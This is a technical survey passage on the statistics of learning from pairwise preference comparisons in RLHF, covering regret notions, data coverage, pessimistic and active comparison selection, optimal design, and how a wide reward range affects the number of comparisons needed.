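A learner can explore a sphere with duels by comparing opposite responses, with feature vectors eᵢ and −eᵢ, where eᵢ is the unit vector of feature i. Their difference is z = 2eᵢ. If ‖θ‖ = 1 and all ten weights are about equally large, such a duel gives about 90% as much information about feature i's weight as the noisy reward in the linear example. After a million duels, the final policy's gap is about 0.00005. The two rewards in each duel average 0 and the best reward is 1, so the duel regret is exactly 1 million.

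A learner cannot combine this gap with low duel regret. Let ρ be the average shortfall of the two responses in a duel. On the sphere, the squared length of their feature difference z is at most 8ρ/‖θ‖, and a label carries at most a quarter of that squared length as information about θ. A learner with total duel regret D therefore gets at most 2D/‖θ‖ of information to divide between the d − 1 directions that matter. The squared error of its estimate is then at least about (d − 1)²‖θ‖/(2D) on the hardest nearby problem. Dividing by 2‖θ‖ gives

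expected gap ≥ (d − 1)²/(4D), approximately.

So in ten dimensions, the product of duel regret and gap is at least about 20. The explorer's product is 50, which is at most about 2.5 times the smallest possible.

Picking a random round would give a gap of D/T, so this inequality also implies that D is at least about ½(d − 1)√T. Duel regret on the sphere therefore grows at least as fast as d√T, even when θ has a moderate length. A pure explorer's duel regret can be as large as T, in which case the inequality permits a gap of order d²/T.

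### Weak regret

Weak regret counts only the better response in each duel, so a learner can pair its champion, the response it currently considers best, with an informative challenger without incurring extra regret.

On the sphere with ‖θ‖ = 1, the learner can compare its champion with responses at right angles to it, taking each direction and its opposite in turn. The reward gap in these duels is about 1, so they are not saturated. In the ten-dimensional example, the champion's loss after t duels is about 200/t, so weak regret over a million duels is roughly 2,000. Duel regret is about 500,000, because each challenger is worse than the champion by about 1. Weak regret here grows only like d² log T, far below the d√T lower bound on duel regret. A lower bound on duel regret therefore does not apply to weak regret, though the converse holds because the average shortfall of two responses is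 never smaller than the shortfall of the better one.

Low weak regret does not guarantee a good policy either. If a prompt has only two possible responses, a learner that always compares them has zero weak regret, because the better response appears in every duel. But if their rewards differ by only 1/√T, the learner may still output the worse one. The conversion with a random round fails because the learner must choose between the two responses in that round, and low weak regret does not require identifying the better one. The conversion works again if the learner names one response as its champion in each duel before seeing the result, and regret is measured only on the champion.

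### The last round, the average prompt and the worst prompt

Policy quality also has more than one definition. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) describes simple regret as the loss of the action taken in the last round. Bubeck and colleagues instead distinguish the recommended arm from the arm played. For a pure explorer, the losses of these two arms can differ greatly. In the sphere example, the last duel still compares two opposite responses and has a loss of 1, while the recommended policy has a loss of 0.00005. Low cumulative regret doesn't guarantee a small loss in the last round either, since a learner that rarely plays a bad arm may still play one in that round.

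Das and colleagues measure a policy by its largest loss on any prompt, but a developer can instead measure its average loss over the prompts that users send. If a policy loses 1 on one of 1,000 equally common prompts and nothing on the others, its worst-prompt gap is 1 and its average-prompt gap is 0.001. Dividing regret by T bounds only the average-prompt gap.

The average-prompt gap and the worst-prompt gap can also fall at different rates. Suppose each prompt has two responses, and the feature differences have length 1 and are spread evenly over all directions in ten dimensions. With ‖θ‖ = 1, a million duels spread over these prompts leave an error of about 0.006 in a typical reward gap. The policy then makes mistakes mostly on prompts whose two responses are nearly tied. These prompts are rare and each mistake loses little reward, so the average-prompt gap is only about 0.00002 and falls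 like 1/T. But with enough prompts, some will have a feature difference in the direction where the estimate is worst, so the worst-prompt gap is about 0.02 and falls like 1/√T.

The hypercube construction gives a bound of d/√T for both the average prompt and the worst prompt. Every prompt in it offers the same responses with the same features, so the near-ties occur on all prompts.

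## How the choice of comparisons decides the quality of the policy

The pure explorers in the previous section spread their comparisons evenly over the directions that mattered. A learner that makes the same number of comparisons but chooses them poorly can end up with a far worse policy. The difference comes from coverage, which is how well the learner can use its comparisons to estimate the reward differences that the final policy depends on.

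### Coverage at one prompt

Suppose a policy answers every prompt with the response that has the highest estimated reward. At some prompt x, let a* be the best response, a the response that the policy gives, and z = φ(x, a*) − φ(x, a). Since the policy chose a, the estimate θ̂ must rate a at least as highly as a*, so z·θ̂ ≤ 0. The gap at this prompt is therefore

z·θ ≤ z·(θ − θ̂) ≤ (radius of the confidence ellipsoid) × √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

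Das and colleagues derive their guarantee from this inequality. The square root measures the learner's uncertainty about z, which depends on both which comparisons went into the Hessian H and how many.

In the earlier example with politeness and correctness, ten comparisons for each feature left a margin of error of 3.0 for the gap between a politer response and a more correct one. If the slopes stay the same, a thousand more comparisons between responses that differ only in politeness would reduce this margin to 2.6, while ten more between responses that differ only in correctness would reduce it to 2.4.

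Poor coverage of bad responses can also harm the policy, because z depends on the response that the policy chose. A policy that maximizes estimated reward tends to choose responses whose rewards are overestimated, and the largest overestimates occur where there is little data.

### Learning from comparisons that already exist

A developer who works with recorded comparisons cannot collect the missing ones. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, construct such a dataset, on which the greedy policy for the maximum-likelihood reward fails. There is one prompt with four responses, and the true weights of the two features are −1 and 0.1. (A third feature, zero for every response, only allows the weights to sum to zero.)

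| Response | Features | Latent reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Of the dataset's n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, and one is between a₂ and a₃. The best response, a₄, never appears, but its coverage is still good because a₁ and a₂ differ by exactly the feature that separates a₄ from a₃.

The trouble comes from the single comparison between a₂ and a₃. The worse response, a₂, wins it with probability 27%. The maximum-likelihood estimate then makes the first weight as large as the limit on θ allows, which is about 1.36 when n is large. Both a₁ and a₂ now look better than a₃ and a₄, so the greedy policy picks one of them and loses at least 1. More comparisons between a₁ and a₂ do not help, and the expected gap stays near 0.27 however large n becomes. (The theorem states the weaker figure of 0.1.)

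A pessimistic learner avoids this mistake. It scores each policy by the lowest average reward that any θ in the confidence set would give it, then picks the policy with the best score. A single comparison leaves the first weight with a standard error of at least 2, so a₁ and a₂ score far below zero relative to a₃. The learner chooses a₃ at first, which loses only 0.1, and switches to a₄ when the data show that the second weight is positive. With the textbook 95% ellipse, this takes about 2,400 comparisons.

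To see why pessimism works in general, write J for a policy's true average reward and Ĵ for its pessimistic score. The gap between the best policy π* and the pessimistic policy π̂ splits into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ has the highest score. The last bracket is at most zero whenever the confidence set contains the true weights, since the score then never exceeds the true reward. That leaves only the first bracket, which is the uncertainty about the best policy. A pessimistic learner therefore only needs data that cover the best policy well, whereas a greedy learner also needs enough data on bad responses to reject them.

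With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting bound on the average-prompt gap is

Cκ √((d + log(1/δ))/n) · Λ, with Λ = √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u).

Here C is a constant and Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the comparisons. The vector u is the average feature vector of the best responses, minus a fixed reference vector v. The factor κ appears because the proof uses the flattest possible slope for every comparison.

The reference vector v is necessary because comparisons only determine differences in reward. Suppose a prompt has two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first weight, so without v the bound would be infinite, even though the learner can easily find out which response is better. Setting v = (1, 0) makes the bound finite. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

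They also prove that no method can improve on the order Λ√(d/n) over all problems whose coverage constant is at most Λ. Their proof uses problems in which each prompt has one response that is either slightly better or slightly worse than a well-tested alternative, and this response appears in only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons (2% when Λ = 10). Cutting this fraction to a quarter of its value doubles the unavoidable gap.

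Maximum likelihood fails in this counterexample because the dataset changes with n so that it always contains exactly one comparison between a₂ and a₃. If these comparisons made up a fixed share of the data, even 1%, the greedy policy would also find the best response eventually. The theorem shows that a greedy learner can fail even when the data covers the best policy well, but it doesn't estimate how often real datasets have this defect.

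Zhu and colleagues connect their result with overoptimization, which Gao and colleagues observed in 2022 when the true reward rose and then fell as a policy trained against a fitted reward. Exaggerated rewards for responses that the data cover poorly could produce this pattern, though the observation alone does not establish the cause. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the usual penalty for departing from the starting model is a practical substitute for pessimism, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

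### Drawing prompts at random

A developer who can still choose which comparisons to collect often draws prompts at random. Das and colleagues prove that this can leave a large worst-prompt gap. Their example has N prompts with two responses each. For N − 1 common prompts, the feature difference between the better and the worse response is z = (1, 0). For one unusual prompt it is z_b = (−1/2, √3/2), which points 120 degrees away from the others. The true weight vector lies halfway between them, at 60 degrees:

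θ = α(1/2, √3/2), with α = 2 log(N − 1).

The better response therefore leads by α/2 = log(N − 1) on every prompt. With N = 1,000, this lead is 6.9, so the better response wins a comparison with probability 99.9%.

Suppose the learner draws T = 50 prompts at random. It misses the unusual prompt with probability 0.999⁵⁰, or 95%. The better response wins all 50 comparisons with probability 95%. Both happen with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, just over 90%.

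In that case the data contain 50 wins for the direction (1, 0) and nothing else. Among vectors of length at most α, the maximum-likelihood estimate is θ̂ = (α, 0). It ranks the responses to all common prompts correctly, but for the unusual prompt it gives z_b·θ̂ = −α/2, so the policy picks the worse response and loses 6.9.

This is the gap on the worst prompt. If users send all 1,000 prompts equally often, the average gap is only 6.9/1,000, or about 0.007. More generally, if a kind of prompt makes up a share p of the pool, T random draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. If it also makes up a share p of what users send, the expected loss from missing it is at most R·p(1 − p)ᵀ, where R is the reward range. For any p, this is at most about R/(eT), which is 0.05 for R = 6.9 and T = 50.

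The average loss would be large if the pool did not resemble the prompts users send. If the unusual prompt made up 20% of actual use but 0.1% of the pool, the average loss would be 1.4.

The theorem also does not show that the worst-prompt gap stays constant as data accumulate, because it applies only when there are far fewer comparisons than prompts. After 10,000 random draws from the same pool, a learner will probably have compared the unusual prompt's responses about ten times, and the chance that it has never compared them is about 1 in 22,000. Random sampling is therefore a poor choice when rare prompts matter as much as common ones and there are too few comparisons to reach them.

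### Choosing each comparison by its uncertainty

Das and colleagues propose Active Preference Optimization (APO), which looks for the comparisons that random sampling may miss. Each round has three steps.

1. For every prompt and every pair of responses to it, compute the uncertainty √(zᵀH⁻¹z).
2. Ask a rater about the prompt and pair with the largest uncertainty.
3. Refit the estimate θ̂ and update H.

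After T rounds, APO averages all its estimates and answers each prompt with the response that this average rates highest.

In the example with 1,000 prompts, APO would reach the unusual prompt by its second round. Comparing the responses to a common prompt reduces its uncertainty about the direction (1, 0), which leaves the unusual prompt with the largest uncertainty. If APO then compares both kinds of prompt equally often and the better response always wins, the estimate points in the true direction, exactly halfway between z and z_b.

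The guarantee follows from the selection rule. APO could have queried the z involved in the final policy's worst mistake in any round, so the uncertainty about that z was never larger than the uncertainty about the comparison APO chose. Each comparison reduces the uncertainty in its own direction, so by a standard lemma the chosen uncertainties sum to at most order √T. Their average, and therefore the worst-prompt gap, falls at least as fast as 1/√T.

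The bound also has a factor of √κ, which the next section examines. In the 50-comparison example, κ is about a million, so √(κd/T) is 200 before the remaining factors are included. The gap cannot exceed 13.8, so the bound is useless here. APO does well in this example because of its selection rule, but its theorem does not guarantee this.

An earlier active method by Mehta and colleagues (2023) chose one response and drew its opponent at random. Its analysis relies on Borda scores, which measure a response's average chance of beating a random opponent. Das and colleagues object that a random opponent would nearly always lose, so the comparisons would reveal little. APO partly shares this problem, because its rule ignores how saturated the next comparison will be. In the example with politeness and correctness, APO's rule ranks z = (1, −1) and z = (1, 1) equally because both have an uncertainty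 of 1.24, although the first would carry nearly twice the weight in the Hessian.

### Tests of active selection

The experiments use a simplified version of APO that selects comparisons in batches and replaces H with the unweighted matrix Σ zzᵀ. It computes the uncertainties once per batch, so a batch can contain many nearly identical comparisons. In the example above, a first batch of 50 could consist entirely of common prompts.

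In one experiment, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, learned to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier replaced human raters. APO's reward model, trained on 5% of a pool of 5,000 comparisons, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. Policies were then trained on each method's reward model, using 10% of the pool for APO and 40% for random selection. APO's policy won 60% of the direct contests, as scored by the classifier.

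The other experiment used gemma-2b, which has about two billion parameters, and single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. A larger reward model, based on Mistral-7b, supplied the latent rewards. Das and colleagues sorted the comparisons by the difference in reward between the chosen and rejected responses, and built a training set of 8,000 comparisons from three groups.

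| Lead of the chosen response | Available comparisons | In the training set |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | about 7,500 (43%) | 4,500 (56%) |
| 1 to 3 | about 6,500 (38%) | 2,500 (31%) |
| more than 3 | about 3,300 (19%) | 1,000 (13%) |

The training set therefore contained more near-ties than the source data. Das and colleagues write that random selection is more likely to hurt performance in such a setting, so the test favoured active selection by design. The training set also left out pairs in which the reward model clearly preferred the rejected response. After each policy was trained on 2,000 comparisons, APO's policy again won 60% of the contests against the policy from random selection. The judge was the same Mistral-based model that had defined the latent rewards.

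These results are now mainly of historical interest. Both language models were small, and no person judged the final answers. In the 2025 experiment by Li, Qian and colleagues with the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, active selection raised the accuracy of the fitted reward by 1.4 points with the one-pass estimator, but by only 0.3 points with full refitting, which is no larger than the variation between runs. That experiment measured only the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, where a rare and badly covered prompt would hardly affect the score.

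### Planning all comparisons in advance

APO needs each answer before it can choose the next comparison, which is awkward when a developer sends thousands of comparisons to raters at once. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, plan the whole dataset before any rater sees it. Their method, ODPO, decides what share π(z) of the budget each available feature difference z should receive. These shares determine the matrix V(π) = Σ π(z) zzᵀ, and ODPO looks for the shares that minimise

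g(π) = max over z of zᵀV(π)⁻¹z.

This is the criterion of G-optimal design, which minimises the largest uncertainty among all available reward gaps. By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, the shares that minimise g also maximise the determinant of V(π). That is the criterion of D-optimal design, which minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid. The minimum of g is d. It cannot be lower, because g is the largest value of zᵀV(π)⁻¹z and the average of these values, weighted by the shares, is always d.

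In the example with 1,000 prompts, the optimal design assigns half the comparisons to the unusual prompt and half to the common ones, so g is 2. Random sampling assigns the unusual prompt one comparison in a thousand on average, so g is 1,000. With 50 comparisons, the largest uncertainty √(g/T) is 0.2 under the optimal design and 4.5 under random sampling, calculated from the average proportions.

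ODPO finds approximately optimal shares with a standard iterative algorithm, collects the labels, and fits θ once by maximum likelihood. Under the optimal design, the uncertainty about every available gap is at most about √(d/T), and the radius of the confidence set is of order √d. The worst-prompt gap is therefore of order d/√T, up to logarithms. Scheid and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for every learner, using a hypercube argument like the one in the previous section.

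The two bounds match only in their dependence on d and T. With d = 16 features and T = 1 million comparisons, the upper bound is 1.95, barely below 2, the largest gap that the assumptions allow. The lower bound is 0.00003. The usual large-sample calculation gives a standard error of at most about 0.012 for any single reward gap, so the upper bound is very loose here. Scheid and colleagues report no experiments on how ODPO performs in practice.

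These bounds contain no κ because the paper assumes rewards lie between −1 and 1. Reward gaps are then at most 2, so no comparison badly saturates the sigmoid. With a wider range, the information in a comparison would depend on the unknown rewards, so a developer could not compute the best design before seeing labels.

The optimal design can also concentrate on very few comparisons. There is always an optimal design with at most d(d + 1)/2 distinct feature differences, which is 136 for d = 16. With a budget of a million comparisons, raters would then judge each of these differences more than 7,000 times on average. This is efficient if rewards are linear in the features, but if they are not, such data would do little to reveal it.

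ODPO also needs the full pool of prompts from the start. Scheid and colleagues show that no strategy can guarantee a small worst-prompt gap if prompts arrive one at a time and the learner can only compare responses to the current one. In their example, every prompt except the last offers responses that differ only in a feature of weight zero. The last prompt's responses differ in the feature that determines the reward, and their rewards differ by 2. The learner gets a single informative label, which is wrong 12% of the time, so its expected worst-prompt gap is at least 0.24 for every T. As with random sampling, the average gap over prompts would still be tiny when T is large.

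### Letting the current policy propose the comparisons

Covering every reward gap equally uses comparisons on gaps between bad responses, which the final policy may not need. Some newer methods instead have the current policy propose responses, and favour those that could be very good. Li and Yan (2025) prove in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that these optimistic methods can take exponentially long to collect the crucial comparison.

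Their setting subtracts a penalty from the reward for departing from a reference policy. The best policy for an estimated reward r then gives each response a probability proportional to e^(r/β) times its probability under the reference policy, where β is the strength of the penalty, not the radius of a confidence set. When β is small, the policy almost always produces the response with the highest estimated reward.

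VPO, an optimistic method, draws two responses from its current policy in each round and records which one a rater prefers. It then chooses a reward function that fits the labels and under which a large improvement over a fixed baseline policy is possible. Li and Yan consider one prompt with a good response of reward 1 and two poor responses of reward 0. The reference policy and the initial policy give all three equal probability. In the simplest version, the baseline always gives the good response.

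With probability 4/9, the first comparison includes only poor responses, so its label contains no information about the good one. VPO can then maximize the predicted improvement by assigning the good response a reward of 0 and at least one poor response the maximum reward, r_max. The next policy gives the good response a probability of at most 1/(2 + e^(r_max/β)), so it will probably compare poor responses again, and those labels won't correct the mistake.

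Li and Yan show that if r_max/β is at least 3, this continues for e^(r_max/β)/2 rounds with probability at least 16%. In every round after the first, the policy falls short of the best one by at least 1/2, so the regret grows linearly over this period. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the period lasts about 11,000 rounds. With β = 0.02, which is within the range that Li and Yan quote as best for InstructGPT, an early RLHF-trained language model, it would last about 10²¹ rounds.

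The exponent r_max/β arises because the learner never compares the good response with another, not because comparisons saturate. The true rewards differ by only 1, so a few dozen such comparisons would reveal the good response's advantage. Without them in the dataset, even a better estimator could not repair the final policy.

An obvious change is to draw one response from the current policy and the other from the fixed baseline. Li and Yan regard two other methods, XPO and SELM, as versions of this idea with the reference policy as the baseline. But if that policy mostly gives bad responses, nearly every comparison becomes saturated. In their second example, the rewards are 0, r_max and r_max − 2. The reference policy gives the worst response almost always and each of the others with probability 1/M. (The paper writes κ for M, but it measures how poorly the reference policy matches human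 preferences, not the slope of the sigmoid.)

The labels then do not reveal which of the two better responses is best, as with the fixed opponent in the discussion of duel regret. The optimistic learner assigns both the reward r_max and gives them equal probability. With constant probability (1/64 in the paper), this lasts for min(M, e^(r_max)/2) rounds, which is 10,000 rounds for r_max = 10 and M = 10,000. The exponent is now r_max alone because saturation causes the delay.

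Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, and also measuring the predicted improvement against the latest policy. As in Doubler, the comparison response improves along with the policy, so comparisons with very poor responses become rare. In the first example, changing the policy also leads directly to a comparison between its old preferred response and its new one.

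The proven regret bound is of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), multiplied by M^β and by factors that grow only polynomially with r_max and the number of responses. For β = 0.1, the exponent of T is 0.52, close to the usual 1/2, and M = 10,000 contributes a factor of only 2.5. For β = 1, the exponent rises to 2/3. The guarantees for the earlier methods grow like √T for every β, so they would be better for large enough T, but their constants are exponential in r_max/β.

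The proof covers a single prompt and treats every response as a separate item, with no shared features that would make a comparison of two responses informative about others. Its bound grows at least with the square of the number of responses, so it is meaningless for a language model, which can write an enormous number of texts. The two lower bounds apply only to particular sampling rules and do not establish how well the best possible learner could do.

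## Whether a wide reward range makes a good policy exponentially costly

Das and colleagues doubt that any sampling rule can make a wide reward range harmless. Their guarantee for APO, the active method in the previous section, is a worst-prompt gap of order

S^(3/2) d √(κ/T),

up to logarithms. The number of comparisons needed to reach a given gap is therefore proportional to κ, or about e^R. Widening the reward range from 5 to 10 multiplies it by 146. The earlier active method by Mehta and colleagues has κ in place of √κ, so its number of comparisons grows like κ².

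In Remark 4.4, Das and colleagues write that they believe the factor √κ is tight. Papers on logistic bandits remove κ from the main term, but they measure reward as a probability, while RLHF judges a policy by latent reward. Das and colleagues conclude that the factor is unavoidable in RLHF but do not prove it. Their lower bound for all learners, d/√T, does not contain κ.

The factor enters their proof in a single step. The radius of the confidence set does not depend on κ, but to bound the uncertainty √(zᵀH⁻¹z), the proof replaces the sigmoid's slope at every comparison with the smallest possible slope, 1/κ. This loosens the bound unless the learner compares only the most saturated pairs.

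### What a saturated comparison reveals

Suppose response A leads response B by either R or R + ε, and the learner wants to know which. After n labels, its estimate of the gap has a standard error of about 1/√(nσ̇(R)). This equals ε when

n = 1/(σ̇(R)ε²).

The table applies this formula with ε = 0.1.

| Lead R of A over B | Labels needed | Expected wins for B if the lead is R | Expected wins for B if the lead is R + 0.1 |
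|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 200 | 190 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 100 | 91 |
| 10 | 2.2 million | 100 | 90 |

In each row, the number of wins for B has a standard deviation of about 10, so the two cases are one standard deviation apart. To identify the right case 95% of the time, the learner needs about 11 times as many labels.

Finding out which response is better is much easier than estimating how much better it is. When the reward gap is 5 or more, a single label almost always gives the right order, while a gap of only 0.1 takes about 1,100 labels to detect with 95% reliability. The size of a wide gap is therefore hard to learn but its sign is easy, and knowing the signs is enough for a policy that always gives the best response.

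### Two good responses and a poor one

The size of a large reward gap can still matter if the learner has to infer indirectly which of two responses is better, as with the fixed reference in the discussion of duel regret. Suppose a prompt has a poor response with reward 0, a good response known to have reward R, and a third response with reward R + ε or R − ε. The final policy has to choose between the last two.

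First, suppose that raters may only compare the third response with the poor one. The two possible gaps differ by 2ε, so each label contributes a relative entropy of about 2σ̇(R)ε². By the inequality from the cosmetics example, the probabilities of a wrong choice in the two cases add up to at least ½e^(−2σ̇(R)ε²T). Choosing ε = √(κ/(2T)), with κ = 1/σ̇(R), makes this sum at least 0.18. In one of the cases, the expected gap is then at least about

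0.065 √(κ/T).

This holds for every learner once T is much larger than κ. Under this restriction, the factor √κ is unavoidable, and learning a good policy takes on the order of e^R comparisons.

If raters instead compare the two good responses directly, the rewards differ by ±ε. The sigmoid's slope there is close to 1/4, so the same calculation gives 0.065 √(4/T) for any R. For R = 10, the restricted learner needs about 5,500 times as many labels to reach the same gap.

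Direct comparisons can remove the dependence on κ when a prompt has few responses. The learner can hold a knockout tournament and decide each match by a majority of labels. The majority almost always picks the better response when the rewards are very different, and a wrong pick between near-equal responses loses little reward. With eight responses, seven matches of about 30,000 labels each are enough to keep the total loss below 0.1 with 95% probability, for any reward range.

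### When Remark 4.4 can hold

In the setting of Das and colleagues, the learner can always compare two candidate responses to a prompt directly. A pair with a small gap isn't saturated, and a pair with a large gap has an obvious winner. This suggests a learner with three steps:

1. Spread comparisons over all available directions until the error in every estimated gap is below 1.
2. Discard each response whose estimated reward is more than 1 below that of another response to the same prompt. The best response survives, and the true gap between any two survivors is at most 2.
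3. Use all further comparisons on pairs of survivors, and answer each prompt with the survivor that has the highest estimated reward.

The first step takes on the order of κd² comparisons, ignoring logarithms and powers of S. The slope in the third step is at least 0.105 if the learner keeps its estimate inside the confidence set from the first step. An optimal design like that of Scheid and colleagues then gives a worst-prompt gap of order d/√T. The constant κ affects only the length of the first step.

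The factor √κ can therefore be avoided for large T, even though the gap is measured in latent reward. The bound of Das and colleagues falls below 1 only after about κd² comparisons, which is also when the first step ends. GINOP's regret bound leads to the same conclusion for a fixed set of responses, because choosing the policy from a random round gives an expected latent gap of order d/√T, plus a term κd³/T that shrinks faster.

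The factor can, however, affect APO's performance. Suppose one prompt has a gap of 10 in the direction z = (1, 0), and another has a near-tie in the direction z = (0, 1). APO always selects the direction with the largest uncertainty. Uncertainty falls about 5,500 times more slowly per label on the first prompt than on the second, so APO keeps selecting that prompt, although its first label almost certainly revealed the better response. Of a million comparisons, only about 180 go to the near-tie. If the near-tie has a gap of 0.1, the final policy chooses the worse response there about a quarter of the time. If half of the comparisons had gone to the near-tie, a mistake would be practically impossible.

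So Remark 4.4 describes a weakness of APO's selection rule more than a limit on all learners. The factor applies more widely when the learner cannot obtain the comparison it needs, for example because the dataset is fixed and pairs every good response with a poor one. It can also apply when users send prompts that raters never saw. If raters only saw prompts with feature differences (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with reward gaps near 10, the choice at a new prompt with difference (1, −1) would depend on the small difference between those gaps.

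### Why a fixed comparison partner causes an exponential factor

The design of some online methods causes this problem. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) introduced XPO, one of the methods from the previous section that use the reference policy as a fixed partner. XPO adds one term to the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The added term lowers the probability of responses drawn from the reference policy, which pushes the policy towards responses it has not tried.

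The extra term addresses a different exponential delay, which comes from never trying the better response rather than from a wide reward range. Xie and colleagues prove that ordinary online DPO can fail even with only two responses if the reference policy almost never gives the better one. When the penalty strength β is below about 0.087, there is a constant probability that every policy in the first ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best in reward minus the penalty. For β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds.

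Other exponential lower bounds also arise without saturation. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step task in which a learner that observes only the total reward needs a number of attempts exponential in the number of features d. Total rewards in this task stay between 0 and 1, so κ would be at most about 5 for comparisons.

XPO's remaining exponential factor does come from saturation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace it to a conversion in the analysis. The comparisons directly limit the error in predicted win probabilities, but the analysis needs the error in rewards:

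error in reward ≈ error in win probability / σ̇(gap to the partner).

If the reference policy's responses have rewards R lower than the current policy's, the division multiplies the error by about e^R and the number of comparisons by about e^(2R). A sharper proof would not fully solve the problem, because the delay in Li and Yan's second example actually occurs.

According to Chen and colleagues, Xie and colleagues conjectured that the exponential dependence might be unavoidable. Like Remark 4.4, this was not a theorem.

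### Replacing the partner in stages

Chen and colleagues propose an algorithm, SE-POPO, that replaces the comparison partner as the policy improves:

1. The reference policy serves as the first partner.
2. For T rounds, the learner compares a response from its current policy with one from the partner, and refits the policy after each label. The refit favours policies that it predicts will often beat the partner.
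3. The learner picks one of the T policies at random as the next partner and repeats the second step, for about R stages in total.

The bonus in the second step depends on the predicted win probability, whereas XPO and similar methods base theirs on predicted reward. For fixed d and small enough β, Chen and colleagues show that the total shortfall in win probability against the partner within a stage is at most of order √T. This bound has no exponential factor because it concerns probabilities that the learner can observe directly.

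A poor partner is still useful at the start, because if the best response beats it almost every time, the learner's policy must also come to win often. A response that beats the partner 75% of the time has a reward at least 1.1 higher. Each stage therefore improves the partner by a roughly constant amount, and about R stages bring it close to the best response.

Differences in win probability then translate back into differences in reward. Let a' be the partner's response, a the policy's response and a* the best one. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever a leads a' by at most 1,

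r(a*) − r(a) ≤ 20R [P(a* beats a') − P(a beats a')].

For instance, if a leads the partner by 1 and a* leads it by 2, a wins 73% of comparisons and a* wins 88%, a difference that is easy to detect.

Intermediate responses would help even a learner that had to estimate the full size of a large reward gap. Estimating a gap of 10 to within 0.1 takes 2.2 million labels if the learner compares only the two responses at the ends. With nine responses in between, spaced 1 apart, the learner can estimate the ten small gaps and add them up. This takes about 51,000 labels, and the number grows with the square of the gap instead of exponentially.

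### How much the polynomial bound improves

The resulting guarantee is that SE-POPO finds a policy with an average-prompt gap of at most ε after a number of comparisons of order

d R⁷ / ε²,

multiplied by the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions and by smaller logarithmic factors. It disproves the conjecture under the paper's assumptions, though a seventh power is large. R⁷ is smaller than e^(2R) only when R exceeds about 6.6, and smaller than e^R only when R exceeds about 21.5. At R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million and κ is 22,000, so the factor in the guarantee for APO is much the smaller of the two, although the two results rest on different assumptions and define the gap differently.

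The main theorem also assumes that the probability of a preference is a linear function of d known features of the two responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model with linear rewards, this probability is σ(z·θ), which is not linear in z. Giving each pair of responses its own feature would restore linearity, but d would then be the number of pairs. Chen and colleagues extend the theorem to other preference models by replacing d with a general measure of complexity. Such a measure could make the bound depend on the reward range again, as the global eluder dimension does.

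### Experiments with changing partners

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B over three rounds of data collection, using a separate reward model in place of human raters. They used a version of their objective that needs less compute, because the full version requires sampling new responses during training.

| Method | Win rate on held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 score |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 36.1 |
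| XPO | 73.0% | 38.2 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 40.1 |

AlpacaEval 2.0 is a public benchmark in which another language model, GPT-4o, judges the answers, with a correction for their length. SE-POPO led on both measures, but its lead over XPO on held-out prompts was only 0.3 points, and the results have no error bars. The experiment didn't vary the reward range, so it cannot test whether the number of comparisons grows polynomially with that range.

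A second experiment is more informative about saturation. It used iterative DPO throughout and changed only the source of the second response. When both responses came from the current policy, the policy after three rounds beat the initial model 91.2% of the time. When one came from the initial model, the figure was 89.4%. The average rewards differed far more, at −0.02 and −2.63. (The printed table has these two rewards the other way round, but the main results and the paper's discussion both indicate that −0.02 belongs to the policy with two current responses.)

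Saturation would produce this pattern. A policy that already beats the initial model nine times out of ten can improve its reward by 2.6 with little effect on its win rate, so comparisons with the initial model provide little signal for further improvement. However, the same reward model produced both the training labels and the final scores, so the extra reward might partly reflect that model's errors.

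### A logistic-bandit result that measures a different gap

The first version of *Efficient Simple Regret Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Bandits*, a January 2026 paper now titled *Learning What to Recommend*, gives an algorithm for logistic bandits whose final choice has a gap of order d/√T, with no κ in the leading term. The later version improves the rate to d/√(κ*T) and proves a matching lower bound. These results might seem to contradict Remark 4.4.

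But the gap in this paper is the best arm's probability of a 1 minus the recommended arm's. Near a saturated optimum, the gap in latent reward is about κ* times as large, so the rate becomes

κ* · d/√(κ*T) = d√(κ*/T).

This contains the square root that Das and colleagues expected. The result does not refute Remark 4.4, and its lower bound even gives an example of the effect for learners that observe single arms.

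In the lower bound's hard problems, every arm's log-odds include the same large term, so every arm is saturated. The arms differ only in small features whose weights have unknown signs. Adding a constant feature to the hypercube in the section on policy quality gives a similar problem, with every arm's log-odds raised to about 4, where κ* is 57. The learner then cannot reliably find the signs of weights as large as √(κ*/T), and its expected latent gap on some problem is at least about 0.15 d√(κ*/T). With d = 10 and T = 1 million, this is 0.011.

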